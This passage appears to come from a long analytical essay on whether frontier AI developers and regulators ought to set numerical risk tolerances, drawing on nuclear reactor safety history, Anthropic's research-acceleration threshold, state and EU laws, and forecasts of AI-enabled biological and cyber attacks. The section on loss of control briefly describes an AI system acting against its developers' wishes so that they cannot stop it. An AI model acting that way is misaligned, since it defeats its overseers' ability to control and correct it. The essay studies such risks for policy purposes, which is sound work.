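That threshold is unusual because it contains a number. Anthropic considers it met if AI capabilities are improving, or if it expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and if automated research plausibly explains much of the difference. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which together produce a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this part of the policy in April and again in July, and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice.

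In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

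Treating the difference between 1.97 and 2 as important would be false precision, because the uncertainty is much larger. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A document dated one day earlier said that Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the document concerned a single model and the announcement concerned the direction of the company's research.

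Now that the threshold has been crossed, Anthropic must get an external review under the policy if it removes so much from the public version of a Risk Report that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. Its conditional promises about competitors also apply. But the factor of two measures the speed of research, and the policy does not convert it into a probability of catastrophe. The risk rating for automated research stayed at "low" in the same period.

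METR could challenge the "less than two" figure because it had the number and some of the data behind it. It had less information about the risk itself. When METR and Anthropic both call a risk low, one might mean one in 1,000 and the other one in a million, and neither would notice the disagreement. Lewis's group could at least check the Reactor Safety Study's calculations and find mistakes.

The public has even less evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. For the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in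 Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### What the laws fix

GovAI notes that AI developers' safety frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. None of the three sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and the European rules also set no threshold for severity, measured in deaths or money.

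| Law or code | Severity in numbers | Words in place of a probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | None | "Acceptable", as each company defines it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk" |

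The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines by wide-reaching effects on areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The code requires each company to describe and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, the company must normally define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and it may add estimates of risk. It must also allow a safety margin, and it may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria.

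This comes closer to a decision rule than anything in the American laws. A company could satisfy the code with either a numerical tolerance or the capability thresholds it already has. The closest nuclear parallel is Part 53. It also leaves applicants to propose the value, but they know that the NRC will accept its own health objectives. The EU's code has no such benchmark. Its coverage is also uneven, because Meta refused to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

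California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves. The law defines catastrophic risk far more broadly than Anthropic does. An incident that killed 60 people would count under the law, while Anthropic's comparison is with COVID-19, a harm roughly 300,000 times the state's minimum. Anthropic says it deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, so the same term can refer to very different events in its main policy and its legal obligations.

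The penalties may also discourage companies from stating numerical risk limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promised to keep the chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000 a year, the state would have a specific claim to investigate, whereas a violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. A legal limit on reactor risk could have caused similar disputes in licensing hearings.

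The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This limit on risk had no number and resembled the AEC's early standard of "no undue risk", which the AEC could back with detailed rules for reactors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

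At the federal level, AI companies have made voluntary commitments. In September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Amodei notes that the accord advocates steps similar to his own proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments concern how companies organise and check their safety work, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed all its procedures without knowing what chance of a catastrophe it had decided to accept.

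## Proposals for AI risk tolerances, and attempts to estimate the risk

Some researchers want AI developers or governments to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues, who made the most detailed case in 2024, would use this risk tolerance mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first choose the tolerance. Analysts would then build a risk model, which traces the steps by which an AI system could lead to a specified harm. They would use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the tolerance without further safeguards, and that level would become the threshold. Before releasing a new AI model, the developer would mostly test for that capability and would not have to rely on a new risk estimate.

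The NRC uses its safety goals in a similar way, to judge its regulations in general rather than individual licences. Koessler and colleagues prefer this indirect use because tests of what a model can do are much more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate suggests is too lenient, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. A company could also compare risk estimates with the tolerance directly. If an estimate exceeded the tolerance, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. If estimates improved, the tolerance could have more influence on decisions.

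These exceptions leave a lot of room for a company that wants to release a model, since it can nearly always find a reason to distrust an AI risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing the tolerance in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but also gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, which would make the total harder to manipulate. They also expect that using the same unit for every danger would help a company notice if it was accepting far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

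SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* proposes tying safeguards more closely to the risk tolerance. A company would state its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, then estimate both for a set of risk scenarios. From these estimates it would derive capability thresholds, each paired with the level of protection required once a model crosses it. The company would have to show that each pair keeps the risk below the tolerance.

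SaferAI argues that companies already choose a risk tolerance implicitly, and illustrates this with a typical argument between two people about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. One fears an attack that kills more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at 5% and finds it acceptable, because holding back seems at least as risky. The two may agree completely about what the model can do, so testing its abilities would not settle their disagreement. SaferAI suspects that some developers already make such estimates in private but do not publish them because "numbers seem unserious".

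A risk tolerance can be set without a death toll. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks in a study for SaferAI, a framework could meet one of the criteria by describing a scenario and giving its probability. That would suit harms such as losing control of an AI system, which are easier to describe than to count.

Koessler and colleagues think that "ideally regulators, but at least companies" should set the risk tolerance, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. SaferAI asks companies to publish a tolerance, but also thinks regulators would find it easier to impose one than to keep rewriting capability thresholds as the technology changes. A reader of SaferAI's post objected that its focus on leading companies leaves out open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A tolerance does little to reduce risk if the most dangerous models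 come from developers who never adopted it.

### Where a number could come from

Koessler and colleagues did not propose a figure. They found that regulators usually look at the risks people accept in daily life, as Starr did, or copy other industries. A few weigh costs against benefits.

Copying existing limits gives little guidance on disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits in one cited survey range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British commission called such an accident unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and acceptable below one in a million. The Swiss figures are one in a billion for fixed installations and one in 100 billion for tunnels. Dutch nuclear rules require an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times rarer, which works out at one in a billion per year for 1,000 deaths.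 On Farmer's line, an accident with ten times as many deaths would be about 32 times rarer.

Part of this variation comes from what each limit covers. A country has many tunnels, so a limit for one tunnel has to be stricter than a limit for all transport of dangerous goods. An AI tolerance could cover one model, one company or the whole industry, and the same number would mean something different in each case. The length of time covered matters too. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months to match the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a 12-month period could miss it.

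Some researchers think AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis because no other industry offers comparable benefits. Maritime regulators did something similar when they calculated airline revenue per death, as a measure of aviation's benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit if much of that benefit came from scientific discoveries that bring their developers little money.

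The nearest thing to a numerical tolerance from 2026 is a benchmark of $1 billion in expected harm per year, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply to cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They calculate the harm AI adds by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the average damage, then subtracting the harm criminals would do without AI. They estimate that, to meet the benchmark, a company with a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion in damage per year.

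The team chose most of the inputs itself and calls the results illustrative. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm rises in proportion to that figure, so the permitted access could be as high as 7.5% at $100 billion or as low as 0.75% at $1 trillion. If the team's other assumptions hold, a public release would exceed the benchmark across the whole range.

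The $1 billion figure comes from California's definition of a catastrophic incident, but the law does not call that much damage acceptable. An average of $1 billion a year could mean a billion-dollar attack every year or a $100 billion attack once a century, so a regulator who worries more about the rare disaster would need a separate limit for it.

Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero, rather than basing the requirement on the dollar figure. Two models from April 2026 had already done so, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. The team wants this threshold to be a minimum for all companies, which could set stricter ones, but notes that nobody yet has the power to enforce it. The team found the evidence on biological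 weapons too thin to support any number.

### A worked tolerance

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not proposals. Suppose a regulator accepts a chance of one in 10,000 per year that someone uses AI to carry out an attack killing more than 1,000 people. The regulator identifies five ways this could happen and divides the tolerance equally among them, so each gets one in 50,000 per year.

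Dividing a limit in this way has a precedent. US regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from gas.

In one of the five AI scenarios, ten groups make a serious attempt each year, and each would have a 1% chance of success with the model's help. Without safeguards, that gives an average of 0.1 successful attacks per year. Safeguards fail when a group gets the help anyway. The largest failure rate the regulator can allow is the scenario's share of the tolerance divided by the risk without safeguards:

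2 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or once in 5,000 attempts.

If each group's chance of success is 0.1% instead, the safeguards may fail once in 500 attempts.

| Change to the example | Safeguards may fail at most |
| --- | --- |
| None | Once in 5,000 attempts |
| 0.1% chance of success | Once in 500 |
| Ten scenarios instead of five | Once in 10,000 |
| 100 attempts a year | Once in 50,000 |
| 100 attempts a year and a 10% chance of success | Once in 500,000 |
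| Tolerance of one in a million | Once in 500,000 |

The calculation only multiplies and divides, so an error in any input changes the answer by the same factor. If analysts assume ten attempts a year and there are really 100, they will accept safeguards that fail ten times too often. If they also underestimate the chance of success by a factor of ten, the safeguards will fail 100 times too often, which has the same effect in the table as a tolerance 100 times too lenient. A company could therefore announce a strict tolerance but use optimistic estimates that let it accept much more risk.

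A developer would also struggle to prove that its safeguards were good enough. To be 95% confident that the safeguards fail less than once in 5,000 attempts, testers would need about 15,000 realistic, independent attempts with no failures. For a limit of once in 500, they would need about 1,500. xAI's limit of one answered question in 20 is 250 times looser than one in 5,000, although xAI's limit counts questions rather than attackers.

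The example assumes that nobody could succeed without the model. If each group had a one in 10,000 chance on its own, ten attempts a year would produce 0.001 attacks per year. That is 50 times the scenario's share of the tolerance, and no safeguard on the model could reduce it. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would therefore usually limit only the increase that AI causes. They would measure that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

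Analysts then have to choose a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, notes that developers use inconsistent baselines and treats this as a problem specific to frontier AI. A company may find a large increase if it compares its new model with a world without AI, but none if it compares the same model with a rival's.

### Forecasts of biological attacks

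Analysts have mostly estimated the biological risk by asking people. In the largest survey on the subject, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

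If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the experts' median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

The safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase and leave 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000 per year. That is ten times the entire tolerance of one in 10,000 in the worked example. The estimate is imprecise because it is a small difference between two medians, but if the experts are roughly right, a regulator who adopted that tolerance would have to require much more than these measures.

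These figures are judgements, and no AI-assisted epidemic has occurred to test them. Most of the experts expected the AI abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists by April 2025.

A later trial tested how well forecasters could predict how much AI helps beginners with practical work. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use the AI models of summer 2025, including some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would finish all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict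 Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. Across the two tests, experts underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult questions about laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help beginners do that work.

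The trial does not show that today's models are equally unhelpful, because they are much stronger than those of summer 2025. Researchers could also easily have missed a real effect, since the percentages suggest that only about five people in one group and four in the other succeeded.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If a regulator set a tolerance of 0.01%, even forecasters in the middle half would disagree about whether the risk exceeded it. After seeing the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median fell to 0.2%, and their answers moved much closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, which may account for some of the agreement.

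The forecasters expected outbreak risk to rise more slowly than beginners' success rate. If a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold difference, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. One reason may be that their estimate included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether beginners can get help from AI. In the worked example, where every attack depends on the model, the risk would have risen fivefold.

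*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk only from attacks in which one to five people start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The calculation starts with the number of people at various levels of training. It then applies the shares who could make a virus, would avoid being stopped and would try in a given year, followed by the chance that an epidemic takes hold and the likely number of deaths. In the main AI scenario, an additional 10% of science graduates gain the laboratory skills, and AI also helps with planning.

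| Estimate of yearly risk | Without this AI help | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute: epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25% to 1.5% |
| Righetti: small-group attack, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers: same attack | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The brackets contain 90% ranges. The medians are close but not independent, because Righetti helped write the institute's survey and the 11 reviewers gave their numbers while reviewing Righetti's report. The range for the AI scenario runs from one attack in about 670 years to one in eight years.

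Righetti drew on past attacks, comparisons with rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. The share of people who would attempt an attack is especially hard to check because so few ever have. Righetti estimates that about three in 100 million science graduates would try each year without AI. If the true share were ten times lower for every group, the risk would be about ten times lower.

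Testing this kind of estimate against history takes a long time. If the yearly risk of an attack were 0.15%, there would be a 98.5% chance of ten years without one, and if the risk were 1%, the chance would still be 90%. Older forecasts have also been hard to score. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in that period, but nothing happened on the scale that such a list of weapons suggests.

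Righetti calculates that the AI scenario would add an average of 12,000 deaths per year, equivalent to about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Models of AI-enabled cyberattack

Even the present cost of cyberattacks is uncertain by a factor of ten, although they happen every day. The $500 billion figure comes from GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which reviews 27 earlier estimates and derives its own from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global spending on security. Losses reported to the FBI came to only $16.6 billion in 2024, since most victims worldwide never report to it.

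SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much risk AI adds. It models nine types of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each of several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, much like the probability of a path through a reactor event tree.

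For attacks without AI, the team used reports on past incidents and had an expert check each model. For attacks with AI, it asked experts to guess how much better attackers would do with an AI model that could solve problems of a given difficulty on two published tests. The team invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Each expert made 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

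The team could not repeat this for all nine scenarios, so for the other eight it had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. The team compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates makes such gaps much larger: if two factors are each 70% too low, their product is 11 times too low. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were in some cases more than ten times Claude's.

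Some of the human estimates were odd as well. One expert's estimate was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that value. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 appeared to increase the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this reduction partly to the simulated experts' estimates, which allowed for AI tools misleading attackers. These estimates also had narrower ranges than the original data, and losing the high values lowered the average. The apparent reduction may therefore come partly from the method.

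The team calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It left out safeguards on the grounds that determined attackers could get past them. In terms of the worked example, its models estimate the risk when attackers have the AI's full help, but not how often they get that help. The models also assume that defenders do not improve. The inputs quickly became outdated as well. The team represented current AI with a score of about 55% on one of the two tests, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93%.

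SaferAI presented the models as a first attempt in the spirit of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and had not yet checked them against real incidents. Fabien, a reader who commented on the summary, doubted that the method was better than asking experts directly for the total damage. A model that multiplies separate factors misses that more criminals will attempt attacks if they become more profitable, and that companies will spend more on defence if losses grow. Fabien added that if experts agree on every small question but disagree about the total, the modellers have only hidden the disagreement in their choice of structure.

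SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and that a breakdown shows where the risk comes from. A company needs that breakdown to decide which step of an attack to block. Fabien's objection is serious when a company compares its total risk with a tolerance, because either missing effect could change the total by more than the experts' uncertainty about a single step.

GovAI has studied a narrower danger, programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) starts from WannaCry and NotPetya, two such programs that spread around the world in 2017, and combines a risk model with a small pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters. Respondents considered a world in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers find the rare software flaws that these programs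 need. For that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and the expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI warns that all these estimates are highly uncertain. They can be tested directly against events only if attackers gain that ability.

There is almost no historical record from which to extrapolate to the largest attacks. In one of GovAI's *Threat Modeling* reports, on the US power grid, Matthew van der Merwe considers a blackout affecting 100 million people for about a week. That would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

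### Reactor methods and loss of control

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is an attempt to adapt PRA, the method behind the Reactor Safety Study, to AI as a whole. It lists reasons why the reactor method does not transfer directly: AI systems adapt to new situations, their workings are poorly understood, and their harms may spread through society in ways that have little to do with a technical fault.

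Rasmussen's team could start from measured failure rates for many pumps and valves. An AI model has no parts whose separate failures add up to a dangerous decision. People who attack a safeguard also learn from failed attempts, so its past reliability predicts less about its future than a valve's does. Analysts can still draw the event tree, but they have to estimate the probabilities of most branches by judgement.

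The risk is hardest to estimate for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. SaferAI plans to cover it eventually, but said in reply to a comment on its summary that it was taking a more qualitative approach. The available numbers come from surveys. In May and June 2026, researchers asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimates for two speeds of AI progress up to 2030.

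| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These estimates do not separate loss of control from deliberate misuse. If the 10% chance were spread evenly over the years to 2100, it would be about 0.14% per year. That is 14 times the tolerance in the worked example, and for a disaster that would kill more than 800 million people instead of 1,000. But the experts gave an overall judgement without calculating it from parts, so there are no steps to check.

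A larger panel would not solve this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds. This process can show how far experts agree, but experts who rely on the same limited evidence can agree and still be wrong.

Forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Members of the public put it at 35%. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts predicted that they would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly.

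## Does leaving out a number avoid false precision or hide the risk accepted?

AI developers who explain why they use capability thresholds mostly say that too little is known about the chance of a catastrophe. They more often argue that the science is too immature for numerical limits than that such limits would be wrong in principle. Koessler and colleagues think a regulator or company should set a risk tolerance anyway, but should not yet base decisions on it alone. SaferAI wants companies to publish one now. Scholars who study reactor safety also worry that people believe official risk figures too readily. US nuclear regulators worked without a numerical goal for about three decades and have had one for 40 years, so most of these arguments can be tested against their experience.

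### Rough estimates and exact limits

Wellock reports that before the AEC began the Reactor Safety Study, Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had produced WASH-740 and was the preferred contractor for the new study, rejected the idea of calculating probabilities. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) recounts that the laboratory thought doing so with such meagre data would be "charlatanism".

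AI researchers and companies had a similar argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought them together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the OECD's account of the discussion, some participants objected that AI changes too fast, has too many uses and has too short a record of incidents for anyone to set limits as those industries do. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

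The reply is right about the timing. AEC staff wrote down their informal tolerance of one major accident in a million reactor-years before Rasmussen's team finished a draft. But nobody could tell whether any reactor met that tolerance, so it is a poor example of how a limit should work.

Brookhaven objected to estimates. False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows, but a tolerance is a choice about how much risk to accept, so it doesn't need that kind of evidence. A speed limit of 50 is exact even if drivers' speedometers are wrong by 10%. But if no car had a speedometer and the police had no radar, the limit would do little except make residents feel safer. A company could likewise announce a strict tolerance that nobody can check.

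The further an estimate is from the limit, the less precise it needs to be. Suppose a regulator tolerates a risk of one in 10,000 a year and its estimates could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way. Any estimate above about one in 300 is still clearly too high, and any below about one in 300,000 is clearly acceptable. Only those in between are inconclusive. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a deadly human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200, but at least half of the forecasters gave 0.3% or more, which is 30 times a tolerance of one in 10,000. The question included outbreaks unrelated to AI, but the answers show that a very imprecise estimate can be enough to judge a risk too high.

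Passing a strict test is much harder. Westinghouse calculated that its AP1000 reactor, whose emergency cooling relies on gravity and convection instead of pumps, would have a core melt once in 2.4 million years. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) argue that nobody can know such a figure. No reactor design runs long enough to measure it, so engineers have to infer it from tests and models of the parts, and nearly all of those models have to be right. A 1% chance that the analysis missed something that raises the true frequency to one in 10,000 a year would by itself add one in a million a year, more than twice Westinghouse's estimate.

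This criticism is strongest for very small probabilities. Analysts can compare an estimate near one in 10,000 with the worldwide record of core melts, as an earlier section did, and find it about right. AI risk tolerances would often be small enough for the criticism to apply. Most people would want a lower tolerance for worse harms, and for a disaster that could kill most of humanity it would presumably be far below one in 10,000 a year. No foreseeable estimate could show that a model met such a limit, but one could suggest that a model exceeded it, which may be the more useful finding.

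### Reassurance with and without numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* that officials use calculation to protect themselves from charges of bias. He called it "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", a line that Downer and Ramana quote. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a resulting contradiction in which practitioners privately know about the errors in their methods while their discipline shows the public "perfect, impersonal objectivity".

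Downer finds the same split in nuclear regulation. At a 2010 meeting with NASA, NRC experts discussed the limits of risk assessment in some detail, but an overview of the meeting warned that overly detailed models "may erode decisionmaker confidence". NRC guidelines from 2004 advised staff not to tell the public "I cannot guarantee", because such statements contribute to outrage. Downer thinks this confidence left nuclear plants unprepared for disasters. At Fukushima, operators borrowed torches from nearby homes to read the gauges, and their emergency plans did not mention using seawater to cool the core.

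The 1975 study is the clearest case of a number used to reassure, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in 1979. But officials had been just as reassuring without calculations. For years the AEC called the worst accidents not "credible". Downer quotes a former safety director of British Nuclear Fuels who treated any accident that had become "inconceivable" as impossible. AI developers can reassure people in the same way by calling a risk "very low" without giving a number.

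A published figure also gives critics something to check, which a phrase such as "very low" does not. Because the 1975 study stated its uncertainty and explained where it came from, Harold Lewis's review group could show that the uncertainty was understated. In *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events* (2011), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette reports that mathematicians compared the study's figures for various kinds of accident with frequencies from operating experience, and that none of the observed frequencies fell within the study's 90% ranges. If the ranges had been sound, about nine in ten should have.

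Shrader-Frechette divides 26 core melts by the world's 442 reactors to get a 6% chance of a melt, but this figure can't be compared with the NRC's target. It isn't a rate per year, and the 26 melts include accidents on Soviet submarines and in experimental reactors, while the 442 are the power reactors operating in 2011. She is more convincing when she objects that the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, counted three "major" accidents without explaining what made an accident major. A narrow definition can make a safety record look better.

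Downer and Ramana make a broader charge, that risk figures legitimised nuclear power itself. They argue that governments place reactors near cities and make thin plans for a disaster because they treat the calculated odds as established fact. They cite Indian Point, 35 miles north of Manhattan, and Vermont's attempt to close an ageing reactor of the same type as Fukushima's after the NRC had renewed its licence. In 2013 an appeals court sided with the plant's operator because the NRC was the sole authority on reactor safety. The Vermont case supports their argument less than it seems to, since the NRC would have had the same authority if it had never calculated a probability.

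The charge fits the 1975 study fairly well, because the study's supporters used it to help renew the limit on nuclear companies' liability, but it fits the 1986 safety goals badly. In 1973, according to *Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991), the US government expected 1,000 commercial reactors by 2000. The fleet peaked at about 112. No new plant started construction between 1978 and 2013, mostly because of rising costs, high interest rates, flat demand for electricity and public opposition. By 1986 there were no new orders for the goals to encourage. The goals did more for plants already running, because the NRC found it harder to demand improvements from a plant that met them.

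AI companies are more like the nuclear industry in 1975. They are expanding quickly, and a flattering risk estimate published now could influence laws and investment before anyone has checked it. This is a good reason to be careful about who calculates and reviews the estimate, but a weaker reason to keep the company's risk tolerance secret, because a company that states how much risk it will accept admits that some risk exists.

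### Choices inside the arithmetic

Two studies in 1977, one by the Union of Concerned Scientists and one funded by the Ford Foundation, agreed about the probabilities and consequences of reactor accidents, but the first recommended against nuclear power and the second recommended it. Shrader-Frechette, in *Risk Assessment and Uncertainty* (published online in 2022), uses them to show that two groups can accept the same estimate and still disagree about what to do. A company that publishes only an estimate therefore leaves out part of the reason for its decision. If it also states how much risk it will accept, readers can tell whether they disagree with its facts or its values.

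According to the OECD account, participants at the Paris summit also argued against numbers because every threshold contains judgements about how safe is safe enough, and people may overlook those judgements when a limit is expressed as a probability. Shrader-Frechette describes an extreme case in which the physicist Herbert Inhaber, working for Canada's nuclear regulator, concluded that solar and wind power were riskier than nuclear power. Inhaber assumed that solar plants would need coal plants as a backup and counted the coal plants' risks as solar ones. The coal risks made up 89% of the risk attributed to one type of solar plant. He assumed that nuclear plants needed no backup, although they were out of service for about a third of the year.

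Readers who saw only Inhaber's conclusion would have missed all this, but Shrader-Frechette could find it because the method was public. Unwritten judgements are harder to find and can be just as odd. Before 1982, risk assessors complained that US safety rules implied spending $30,000 to save the life of a car passenger and $5 million to save the life of a steelworker. Probably no official ever decided that a steelworker's life was worth about 170 times as much as a car passenger's. The difference came from separate agencies making separate rules, and it became visible only when someone calculated the cost per life saved.

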